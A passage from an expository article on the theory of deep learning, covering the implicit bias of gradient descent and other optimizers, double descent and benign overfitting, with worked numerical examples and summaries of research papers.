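rate of change of σ = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · pull,

where the pull is the rate at which the loss falls as that piece of the table grows. With N = 1 there is no factorization, and σ grows at a rate equal to the pull. With N = 2 the rate is also proportional to σ, so small singular values grow slowly and large ones quickly.

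To see how strong the effect is, suppose two pieces start at a size of one millionth, with a constant pull on each, and the pull on the first is twice as strong.

| Number of matrices multiplied | Size of the second piece when the first reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.000008 |

With two matrices and a start of one hundredth instead, the second piece would already have reached 0.1. Small starting weights thus separate the pieces in time. The first piece grows until it has fit its share of the data and the gradient no longer changes it. The next one becomes large only later. If one or two pieces are enough to fit all the data, training ends before the others have grown. Cao, Qian and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for steps of finite size in *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*. In their result, training reaches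 a table of rank R after R separate escapes from points where the gradient nearly vanishes.

Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on 100-by-100 tables of rank 5 and rank 10. Products of three or four matrices recovered the tables much more accurately than products of two when few entries were known, but every depth did well when many were known. The same experiments cast doubt on the nuclear norm conjecture, because with few known entries the learned tables had a larger nuclear norm than the known entries required and a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values matter.

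*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) uses a small counterexample to show that gradient descent does not always find the matrix completion with the smallest nuclear norm. The example is a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix with six known entries, each equal to 1 or 100. One completion has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400, the smallest possible. Another has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient descent with very small steps and vanishingly small starting values finds the rank-one completion. The missing entry in the second row and fourth column is 1 in the completion with the smallest norm and 10,000 in the one gradient descent finds.

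### A bias that no norm describes

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) uses a 2-by-2 table to rule out the possibility that some other norm describes the preference. The top-left entry, m, is missing, the top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, and the bottom-right entry is 0. The usual matrix norms are smallest at m = 0, and every norm grows without limit as m does.

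Minimizing rank gives the opposite answer, because the table gets closer to rank one as m goes to infinity. The determinant of the completed table is m · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1, so its rank is two for every finite m. But the product of the two singular values is always 1, so as the larger one grows with m, the smaller one shrinks toward zero. At m = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01, and the table is almost rank one.

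Razin and Cohen prove that gradient descent with vanishingly small steps and balanced starting matrices never changes the sign of the determinant. If the determinant starts positive, the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries must stay larger than the product of the other two. As training fits the three known entries, the product of the other two approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so the top-left entry must grow without limit. Every norm of the matrix therefore diverges, while its effective rank falls toward one.

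For common random starts, the determinant is positive with probability one half, no matter how small the starting weights are. If it is negative, the argument does not apply, so two runs that differ only in their seed may treat the missing entry very differently. The example does not require the bottom-right entry to be exactly 0. If that entry is 0.01, putting 100 in the missing place gives a table of rank one, and the proof still shows that half of all starts lead to norms far above the minimum.

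Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank describes the bias better than any norm does. They found a similar tendency in experiments with tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions and correspond to a certain kind of nonlinear network. But Vardi's (2022) survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reports a proof that training with squared error does not minimize the rank of the weight matrices in some two-layer ReLU networks with small datasets.

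Vardi also describes a negative result for a single ReLU unit trained with squared error. No function of the weights always singles out the exact fit that gradient descent reaches from zero, because such a function would need to have the same value at all nonzero weights. The bias can still be described approximately, since the learned weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest exact fit. So a strong bias can lack the kind of formula that works for linear models.

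### Margins in classification networks

For classification, the theory covers more nonlinear networks. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) extended part of the maximum-margin result for linear classifiers to networks in which multiplying all weights by any c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks with L layers have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added in each unit), since each layer contributes one factor of c.

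For a network with output f(x) and labels y of +1 or −1, Lyu and Li define the normalized margin as

(smallest value of y f(x) on the training data) / ‖w‖^L.

Dividing by ‖w‖^L removes the effect of making all the weights larger. They replace the numerator with log(1/loss) to get a smoothed margin. The exponential loss adds up exp(−y f(x)) over the training examples, so the example with the smallest y f(x) dominates the sum. As the weights grow, the difference between the two numerators, divided by ‖w‖^L, therefore shrinks toward zero. They prove that the smoothed margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. The result also covers the logistic loss. For ReLU networks, it assumes vanishingly small steps.

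A margin that never decreases need not reach its maximum. Lyu and Li show that any direction the weights approach satisfies the conditions for a stationary point (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions) of the problem

minimize ‖w‖² subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example.

In a linear model, these conditions hold only at the best solution. In a network, the best solution must satisfy them, but Vardi points out that a solution can satisfy them without being even a local optimum, just as a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum. A network may have many such stationary points, and the theorem does not specify which one training approaches from a given starting point, so it does not imply that two runs learn the same classifier.

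The margin here is also a property of the weights, and what it means for the learned function depends on the architecture. Vardi compares deep networks without nonlinear units, which can compute only linear functions. In fully connected networks of any depth, if gradient descent brings the loss to zero, it finds the classifier with the widest ordinary margin, as it does in a plain linear model. In diagonal networks, it favors sparse classifiers.

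As in the linear case, training approaches these limits slowly. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST and found that the normalized margin was about 0.00018 and still growing after 10,000 passes through the data. Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised it to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes. Longer training also increased the distance from both training and test images to the decision boundary. But if training stops at a fixed small loss, the starting scale matters again. Vardi cites a result for diagonal networks in which a starting scale that is large relative to the final loss leads to the Euclidean preference rather than the sparse one.

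### How the optimizer changes the preference

All these results assume gradient descent or something close to it, but engineers often use other optimizers. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. In the two-weight example, the gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), but the division makes both weights move by about the same amount. If they start at zero, they stay about equal and end near (2/3, 2/3), the exact fit whose largest weight is as small as possible.

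*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves the corresponding result for linear classifiers. Adam approaches the weight vector that separates the classes by the most among those with the same largest absolute entry, whereas gradient descent does so among vectors of equal Euclidean length. AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately, has a similar bias. If each step moves a weight by at most η and weight decay shrinks it by ηλ times its size, the decay exceeds the step once the weight is larger than 1/λ, so no weight can settle above that cap. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) shows that, if AdamW converges, it reaches a stationary point of the training loss subject to this cap.

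The direction Adam approaches also depends on the batch size. The result for Adam assumes that every step uses all the training data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports experiments on random Gaussian data in which Adam with one example per step approached a different direction from full-batch Adam, closer to the one that gradient descent finds. The paper also proves that, for one special family of datasets, Adam with one example per step approaches the same direction as gradient descent.

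Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and changes each update so that the update's singular values are about equal. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon* showed that, for linear classifiers with several classes, an idealized version that makes these values exactly equal favors the widest margin relative to the spectral norm (the weight matrix's largest singular value).

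In practice, Muon equalizes the singular values only approximately, because it uses a fixed number of rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration and adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that these two details change which solution Muon approaches. For linear classifiers on separable data, it approaches the widest margin relative to the Frobenius norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of all the entries, just as gradient descent does. This is probably because gradients shrink toward zero late in training. Once they are tiny compared with the constant, a fixed number of rounds only rescales them, so each update is nearly an ordinary gradient step. They also show that the spectral preference returns if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of training time.

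### Step size, noise and flat regions

Most of the proofs above assume vanishingly small steps, but the larger steps used in practice also bias which solution training picks. Near a minimum, the loss along a single direction is approximately ½hu², plus a constant, where u is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. A gradient step of size η multiplies u by 1 − ηh, so the distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and at a minimum with curvature 25 each step overshoots and increases the distance by half. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness, the curvature in its most curved direction, exceeds 2/η.

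Networks often train at this limit. Vardi describes experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which the sharpness rose during training until it reached 2/η and then hovered there, a behavior called the edge of stability. The loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over the long run. Huang and Deng attribute the hovering to higher-order terms in the loss, which push the weights back toward flatter regions when the weights begin to oscillate. They add that the noise in SGD is strongest in the most curved directions, so it dislodges the weights from sharp regions more easily than from flat ones. At the same step size, SGD usually ends in flatter regions than gradient descent on the full data.

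These effects can change which function a network learns. For diagonal networks, Vardi reports that large steps can produce the sparse solution where small steps produce the Euclidean one. Adding fresh noise to the labels at every step also leads to sparse solutions, even when the initial weights are large.

Many researchers expect flat minima to generalize better. If small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, the weights need little precision to fit the training data, and the solution is simpler in that sense. Some bounds on test error become tighter when the loss stays low across a wide region, and experiments often link larger steps and smaller batches to better generalization.

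But the usual measures of flatness depend partly on which weights a network uses to compute a function. Consider a network with two weights, a and b, that predicts abx for an input x. It is trained on the input 1 with the label 1, and its loss is half the squared error. Every pair with ab = 1 fits this example exactly and computes the same function. The sharpness at such a pair is a² + b², which is 2 for (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first pair but not at the second. The sharpness of a trained network is therefore not enough to predict its test error.

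Other evidence limits what flatness can explain. Arora and colleagues point to experiments in which gradient methods with little or no noise still generalize, so generalization does not require noise. Huang and Deng note that some kinds of label noise can reverse SGD's tendency to move toward flat regions. They favor a different measure, local entropy, which is high where many low-loss solutions lie close together.

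### How much carries over to deep networks

The most precise results are for networks that compute linear functions or products of matrices. For regression with nonlinear networks, Vardi concluded in 2022 that researchers did not understand even extremely simple models. For classification, Lyu and Li's theorem does not cover networks with bias terms, although the margin kept growing in their experiments on such networks. The theorem also does not cover the skip connections in ResNets, which several of the experiments described earlier used.

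Reviews from 2026 report more progress in understanding how training proceeds than in understanding where it ends. In *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias, and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent in Deep Learning*, Min, MacDonald and Vidal describe a preference for simple solutions that acts during training, and a self-stabilizing mechanism that explains why large steps work. Huang and Deng describe equations that track how features change in infinitely wide networks. They list the gap between these infinite-width limits and networks of realistic width as an open problem. They also find that the change from lazy to rich training is sudden in some models and gradual in others.

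In both the experiments and the solvable models, training favors some exact fits over others, and which ones it favors depends on the architecture, the scale of the initial weights and the optimizer.

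## Double descent: why test error peaks and then falls as models grow

A preference among exact fits matters only once a model is large enough to fit the training data exactly in more than one way. In double descent, test error first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible, and then falls again. A linear model with two training examples shows where the peak comes from.

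### One noisy label

Suppose the label equals the first entry of the input, so the true weights are (1, 0, 0). The training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 1). Both labels should be 1, but a measurement error makes the second 1.1. We fit three models, which use the first entry, the first two entries and all three entries, respectively.

With one weight, no exact fit exists, and least squares gives 1.05. With two weights, an exact fit needs w₁ = 1 and w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1.1, so the only solution is (1, 1). With three weights, many exact fits exist, and the shortest is about (1, 0.01, 0.10).

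| Weights in the model | Learned weights | Squared distance from the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.05) | 0.0025 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 0.01, 0.10) | 0.01 |

For isotropic inputs, the last column is also the expected squared error on new inputs. This error is largest for the middle model, which has as many weights as training examples. The second entry differs by only 0.1 between the two training inputs, so its weight must be ten times as large as the error it fits. The third entry differs by 1, so a small weight on it can fit the same error. The largest model could still fit the data with (1, 1, 0), which would give the same error on new inputs as before, but the minimum-norm rule selects a solution with a smaller norm.

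*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains how the same thing happens in high dimensions. When there are nearly as many training inputs as weights, a new random input lies mostly in the span of the earlier ones, with only a small part outside it. The data are then badly conditioned, meaning that the inputs vary so little in some directions that a small change in the labels produces a large change in the weights. At the threshold, only one weight vector fits the data, and it has to be very long to fit the noise. With many more weights than examples, each input has a large part outside the span of the others, so short weight vectors can fit the data.

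In the earlier calculation, models trained from two different seeds did not disagree at all at exactly this size. The training data fully determine the model at the threshold, yet test error is highest there.

### The curve for a linear model

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the whole curve for the minimum-norm solution. Let γ = p/n be the number of weights per training example, r² the squared length of the true weight vector (the signal) and σ² the variance of the label noise. The inputs are isotropic with independent entries, and n and p are both large. The excess error is the expected squared error on new inputs, leaving out the noise in the new labels themselves. It approaches

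σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formula gives these values.

| γ | Error from label noise | Error from missed signal | Total excess error | Mean squared prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.45 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

Below the threshold, the model misses no signal on average, so all of its error comes from noise. The noise term grows without limit as γ approaches 1 from either side. Beyond the threshold it shrinks again, because the model can fit the same noise by spreading small weights over more entries. But the n training inputs also span a shrinking share of the p dimensions, so the model misses more of the signal, as in the student and teacher models of Advani and Saxe.

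A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 5. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution does better than that only when γ is above 1.25. Its error falls to a minimum of 3.47 at a γ of about 1.8, then rises toward 5. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, the solution never beats the zero prediction past the threshold.

The last column shows a very large model, with γ = 10, whose predictions have a mean square of 0.61, compared with 5 for the true ones. Training runs that start at zero still agree exactly, and fresh noise in the training labels would barely change their predictions. As γ grows further, the predictions shrink toward zero for every input, so they become fully determinate but useless.

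### When the second descent goes below the first

In this example, no model past the threshold does as well as the one at γ = 0.5, because in the formula the p features in the model account for the entire signal at every γ, so a larger model gains no information from its extra features. In practice, people add features because they expect them to carry information that the others lack.

Hastie and colleagues therefore also studied models that omit some of the relevant features. If the features are independent, the model cannot predict the omitted features' contribution to new labels, and in training that contribution acts like additional label noise. Suppose the omitted share of the signal is (1 + γ)⁻ᵃ, which falls as the model grows. With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and a = 1.5, the lowest excess error below the threshold is about 4.9. Past the threshold, the error falls to a minimum of about 4.3 near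 γ = 3.5, so the best model is now overparameterized. Beyond that size the error rises again, because the added features contribute too little signal to make up for the shrinking predictions.

The error can also keep falling. In a third model of Hastie and colleagues, a few hidden quantities determine the label, and every feature is a noisy measurement of those quantities. Each feature is unreliable alone, but many together give an accurate estimate of the hidden quantities. In plots with 20 hidden quantities, the error fell throughout the range beyond the threshold and was lowest in the limit of very large models. This is possible because the directions in which the inputs vary most are also the ones that matter for the label. If the true weights are not specially related to those directions, the curve looks much like the isotropic one.

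### The founding experiments

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, trace the peak to work on linear models in the late 1980s and to work in the early 1990s that applied statistical physics to simple classifiers. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, the journal version of the paper quoted earlier on the U-shaped curve, named the pattern and presented it as general. They found it in fully connected networks trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10, the SVHN house numbers and the TIMIT speech recordings. They also found it in ensembles of decision trees and in linear regression on random features, which are fixed random functions of the input. Their explanation was that the norm of the minimum-norm solution shrinks as the model grows, and that solutions with smaller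 norms tend to generalize better.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested for double descent in deep networks. They widened the layers of image networks, up to the standard width of 64 for ResNet-18, and enlarged the internal representation of Transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained each size for a long, fixed time, such as 4,000 passes through the data for ResNet-18. In some experiments, they replaced up to 20 percent of the training labels with random wrong ones.

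| Network | Data | Test error near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | A plateau with clean labels, a peak with label noise |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | A peak even with clean labels |
| Five-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-100 | A peak even with clean labels |
| Six-layer Transformer | German–English and English–French translation | A peak without added noise |

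Label noise, random changes to the images and additional examples all make the training data harder to fit. Each increased the network size needed to fit the data, and the peak in test error moved to larger networks as well. This is good evidence that the peak depends on the network's ability to fit the data and not on a particular number of parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues do not think the peak in test error requires randomness in the labels. They expect the same peak if someone alters the labels by a fixed rule too complicated for the networks to learn, even though a perfect classifier could predict every label. In their view, label noise matters because it widens the mismatch between the target and what the model family can easily represent. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that label noise strengthens the peak and shifts it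 to larger models, but concludes that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning.

To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of training examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error close to zero. This number depends on the optimizer, the length of training and the labels as well as the architecture. They hypothesize that anything that raises effective complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above n, the number of training examples. When it is close to n, raising it may help or hurt.

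The hypothesis is informal because Nakkiran and colleagues chose the cutoff for "close to zero" by rule of thumb and have no formal account of how far from n counts as well above it. A defender could therefore attribute many contrary results to the region near n. Larger models may also not always be better past the peak. Stephenson and Lee point out that linear models reach their lowest error at some finite size and then get worse, as in the isotropic example, where error rises from 3.5 to 4.61.

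### Longer training and more data

Longer training raises effective complexity because it lets a network fit more examples. If the hypothesis is right, a single network should therefore show double descent as it trains. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in large ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise. Test error fell, rose as the networks began to fit the noisy labels, and fell again. Test error fell and then rose in medium-sized networks that could barely fit the data by the end of training, and it only fell in the smallest networks.

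Stephenson and Lee repeated the experiment with label noise between zero and 10 percent, using ten seeds for each setting. The second descent during training appeared only in the wider networks, and only when more than about 2.5 percent of the labels were noisy. At the higher noise levels, test error did not fall below its first minimum, so stopping early still gave the better network.

One explanation for the rise and fall of test error during training is that networks learn some features faster than others. If noise mainly affects the features learned quickly, test error rises in the middle of training, then falls as the network learns informative features that take longer. In support of this, removing certain features from the images eliminated the second descent, though the networks also generalized less well. Changing the training dynamics also eliminated it, and test performance was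 as good as before or better. Training time still raises effective complexity under the changed procedure, so crossing the threshold cannot be the whole explanation.

Changing the number of training examples can also move a fixed model across the threshold, so more data can increase its test error. Nakkiran's linear example has 1,000 weights, a signal of r² = 1 and noise of σ² = 0.01.

| Training examples | Excess error |
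|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Going from 900 to 990 examples multiplies the error by five. Each new example reveals more of the signal, but near the threshold it also makes the data worse conditioned, and the second effect is larger. In Nakkiran and colleagues' translation experiments, Transformers of certain sizes likewise did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000, although more data helped at most sizes.

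### Removing the peak

All these curves come from models that fit noisy data as closely as they can. Ridge regression adds the penalty λ‖w‖² to the average squared error, so it doesn't fit the data exactly. For isotropic features, Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty is λ = σ²γ/r². The next table compares ridge regression with this penalty to the minimum-norm solution, again with r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

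| γ | Excess error, minimum-norm solution | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1 | grows without limit | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

With a tuned ridge penalty, the peak disappears and error rises smoothly with size. Choosing the penalty does not require knowing r² and σ². Leave-one-out cross-validation tests each candidate penalty on examples left out of the fit one at a time, and the penalty it selects does as well as the best one when n and p are large. In an example where omitted features matter, the best size for a tuned ridge model is close to γ = 1, which is the worst size for a model without a penalty.

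A penalty is not always useful, however. In the model with hidden quantities, the best penalty approaches zero as the model grows very large. The noise in the many features already acts much like a ridge penalty, so the minimum-norm solution needs no additional one.

In deep networks, early stopping has a similar effect. Nakkiran and colleagues note that double descent usually disappears from their results if training stops at the best moment, and OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, limits the claim to networks trained without early stopping or regularization. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because a network never reaches the threshold if training stops before it fits the training data. The one exception was ResNets trained on clean CIFAR-100 labels, which had a peak even with the best stopping time. Regularization also has to be strong enough. A five-layer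 network trained with a fixed amount of weight decay and 20 percent label noise still showed double descent.

Averaging the predictions of many networks is another way to remove the peak. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, compared single networks trained by SGD with an approximate Bayesian average. They added random noise to the gradient steps so that training kept visiting different parameter settings, visiting more plausible ones more often, and averaged the predicted probabilities over eight such runs. On CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise, the test loss of single five-layer networks had the usual peak, while the average had no pronounced peak.

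The effect was clearest when all labels were random. The right prediction is then 10 percent for each of the ten classes, which gives a loss of log 10, or 2.303. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659 because their predictions were overconfident, while the Bayesian average had a loss of 2.303. Both used the same architecture at the same width, so the peak depends on using a single fit from the model class and not just on the size of that class.

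The word "compression" in the title refers to a theory that treats prediction as a problem of encoding data in few bits. Cheng and Spiegel use it to bound the excess test loss of the best-fitting model by a sum of four terms:

- a term for the mismatch between the truth and the model class, which can also be negative
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing which member of the class produced the data
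- the cost of an imperfect prior, the assumption about which parameter settings are plausible before any data arrive
- the gap between the single best-fitting model and the Bayesian average.

The unavoidable term cannot fall as the model class grows, so any second descent in the bound has to come from the other terms. With random labels the mismatch term is zero, and the large measured gap makes the last term the most likely source of the peak. But the researchers did not estimate the unavoidable term or the prior term for their networks, and they do not know how close the bound is to the true loss. Their sampling method is also approximate, although longer runs and smaller steps barely changed the average's loss. Averaging ordinary SGD networks worked less well. With 20 percent label noise, test error fell steadily with width once the average included 32 networks. With random labels, averaging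 16 networks shrank the peak but did not remove it.

### Counting parameters differently

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, question whether double descent contradicts classical statistics. They repeated the non-neural experiments of Belkin and colleagues and found that in each one, the method of adding parameters changed at exactly the point where the second descent began.

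Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and makes one prediction per leaf. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree. A tree cannot usefully have more leaves than training examples, so after reaching that limit they added parameters by averaging more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. As they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, test error either fell and then rose, or leveled off. It only fell when they added trees with the number of leaves fixed. Double descent appeared when they added leaves first and then trees, and they could move or remove the peak by switching to trees earlier. They found the same result with boosting, which trains trees in sequence to correct one another's errors.

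Curth and colleagues find that linear regression on random features can also grow in two ways, though it seems to have only one. They prove that the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step combines all p features into n new ones, using the training inputs but not their labels. The second fits those n features by ordinary least squares. Past the threshold, the number of fitted features therefore stays at n, and extra raw features only improve the n combinations. By alternating between fitting more combinations and adding more raw features, they produced curves with several peaks, some well past p = n.

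They then replaced the parameter count with a measure of how many parameters each method effectively uses when it predicts unseen inputs. The double descent curves become U-shaped when plotted against this measure, because the effective number of parameters does not increase past the threshold. Wilson presents related evidence for a ResNet and a linear random-feature model. In both, test error during the second descent closely follows the effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine.

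This resolves the conflict with the classical account for the methods that Curth and colleagues studied. Test error still falls as the raw number of parameters, which is what a designer chooses, grows past the threshold. But in these methods, adding capacity past the threshold mostly means adding parameters that average the fit or give it better features to work with, rather than making it more flexible in any way that affects its predictions.

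### Does the peak matter in practice?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, two of the same researchers, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), later doubted that double descent deserves an explanation of its own. They class it among "edge case" phenomena, which surprise researchers but rarely cause problems in practice. Engineers usually regularize their models or stop training early, and either can remove the peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that this may be why studies of how error changes with size in language models and vision Transformers generally find no peak. They still see value in the research where it improves general theories, such as accounts of memorization or of the bias-variance trade-off.

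Their point about practice is sound, but the missing peak is weak evidence about what happens past the threshold. If training stops before a model fits its data, Nakkiran and colleagues would also predict a smooth curve. The whole curve may lie below the threshold, where classical statistics also predicts that larger models will do better for a while.

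## Benign overfitting: how a model can fit noise and still predict well

When a model fits every training label, each wrong label changes the learned function. Researchers call overfitting benign when these changes add almost no error on new inputs and the model still learns the signal. With the isotropic inputs of the previous section, a very large model eliminated the effect of the noise but lost the signal too, so benign overfitting needs inputs with more structure.

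### A simple part and a spiky part

A model can fit noise and still predict well if it learns a smooth curve close to the truth, with a narrow spike that reaches the wrong label at each mislabeled training example. This function fits all the training data, but a new input almost never lands on a spike, so the smooth part determines nearly all predictions.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* when the minimum-norm solution has this form. They split the variation in the inputs into directions, each with its own variance λ. Directions with large variance affect every prediction. Each direction with tiny variance hardly affects any, but thousands of them together can distinguish each training example from the others. The minimum-norm solution can therefore predict from a few high-variance directions and fit the noise with the many low-variance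 ones, where it has little effect on predictions.

To make this exact, sort the variances from largest to smallest and set aside the k largest. Two effective ranks measure how many directions remain:

rₖ = (sum of the remaining λ) / (largest remaining λ),

Rₖ = (sum of the remaining λ)² / (sum of the remaining λ²).

Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and both are close to 1 if a single direction dominates. The split index k* is the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where n is the number of training examples and b is a constant. Beyond k*, there are enough directions with similarly small variance to store the noise. The split is used only in the analysis, not in the fitting.

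If k* is small compared to n, label noise of variance σ² adds an expected squared error of order

σ²(k*/n + n/R),

where R is the second rank at k*. The term k*/n is the usual price of estimating k* weights from n noisy examples, and n/R is the noise that leaks from the small directions into new predictions. Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, so the formula is accurate up to a constant factor. If k* is not small compared to n, the excess error is at least a constant multiple of σ².

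For the model to recover the signal, the total variance divided by the largest variance must also be small compared to n. Otherwise, the low-variance directions absorb the signal along with the noise. Very large isotropic models fail this condition because their p directions have equal variance, so the ratio equals p.

### An example with 100,010 directions

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the inputs have 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001. The true label depends only on the first ten. As long as any of those ten remain, rₖ is at most 20, far below 1,000. Once all ten are set aside, the remaining variances add up to 10, and both ranks jump to 100,000. So k* is 10, and the noise cost is about

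σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = σ²(0.01 + 0.01).

We can also work out the second 0.01 by hand. The part of a training input that lies in the small directions has a squared length of about 10. For two different inputs, these parts are almost at right angles, with a dot product of about 0.03. Adding e/10 times this part of an input to the weights fits an error e in that input's label. It changes the prediction by e on that input but only by about 0.003e on another. The changes from a thousand such errors with random signs add up to about 0.1σ on a new input, or 0.01σ² when squared.

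The stored noise is large. Each addition has a squared length of e²/10, and together they have one of about 100σ². If σ² and the squared length of the true weights are both 1, nearly all of the learned weight vector is stored noise. This noise does little harm only because new inputs vary so little in the directions of the additions. If inputs varied more in those directions, the noise would make predictions worse.

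The small directions also shrink the useful weights, as a ridge penalty would. Here the useful weights keep about 1,000/(1,000 + 10), or 99 percent, of their size. In the next table, the small directions change while the ten large ones and the 1,000 examples stay the same.

| Number of small directions | Variance of each | Noise cost, roughly | Share of the true weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | σ²(0.01 + 0.1) | 99% |
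| 100,000 | 0.0001 | σ²(0.01 + 0.01) | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | σ²(0.01 + 0.001) | 99% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001 | σ²(0.01 + 0.0001) | 50% |

Spreading the same total variance over more directions reduces the prediction error caused by fitting noise. But if each new direction has the same variance as the old ones, their total variance grows until the model loses half the signal. We can't tell which will happen from the number of parameters alone.

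Fitting the training labels exactly can require many more examples, even when every label is correct. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a simplified model with one useful direction of variance 100 and 50,000 useless ones of variance 1. With 500 examples, the minimum-norm solution keeps half of the signal, and its test error is about a quarter of that of a model that always predicts zero. Another weighted sum of the training inputs reaches the same test error with about 15 examples, but its predictions overshoot the training labels.

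Bartlett and colleagues show that when inputs vary along infinitely many directions with fixed variances, overfitting is benign only in narrow cases. For instance, if the variance along the kth direction falls like 1/(kᵃ (log k)ᵇ), overfitting is benign only for a = 1 and b > 1, where the sum of the variances is barely finite. Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. The inputs then need only a few strong directions plus a little equal variation in all the others, as in the example. The theorem assumes that an input's components along different directions are independent, which does not hold for the features of a neural network, even in the lazy regime. Bartlett and colleagues left the extension to deep networks as an open problem.

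### Storing noise without expressing it

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, distinguishes two quantities that also differ in the example. Storage is the information a trained model retains about the noise in its training labels, and it is the same for every model that fits all the labels. Expression is how much the prediction on a new input depends on the training sample and seed. Nikolaou measures expression in bits. It is 0 if the prediction is always the same and 1 if the prediction is equally likely to be either of two classes.

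He compares five methods on an artificial task with 4,096 examples. One feature of the input predicts the label, 16 others are irrelevant, and on average 15 percent of the labels are wrong. Each method fits all but about 0.1 percent of the training labels, which amounts to storing about 2,400 bits of noise.

| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize and smooth | 0.007 | 0.1% |
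| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.642 | 12.5% |
| Single full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1% |

Nikolaou built the first method to show that a model can fit noise and still predict well. It returns the memorized label if the input is in the training set, and otherwise takes a majority vote among the training examples that share the useful feature. The majority vote corresponds to the smooth curve, and the memorized labels correspond to the spikes.

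A model with low expression can still predict badly. A method that gives the same wrong answer whatever the training sample has zero expression, so Nikolaou's bounds on excess error include a second term for this kind of error. For the minimum-norm solution, his measure of expression corresponds to the error from noise in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

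Fitting noise usually makes a real network's predictions somewhat worse. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by how their test error changes as the number of training examples grows without limit.

| Class | Regression | Classification with K equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Excess error goes to zero | Error approaches the lowest possible |
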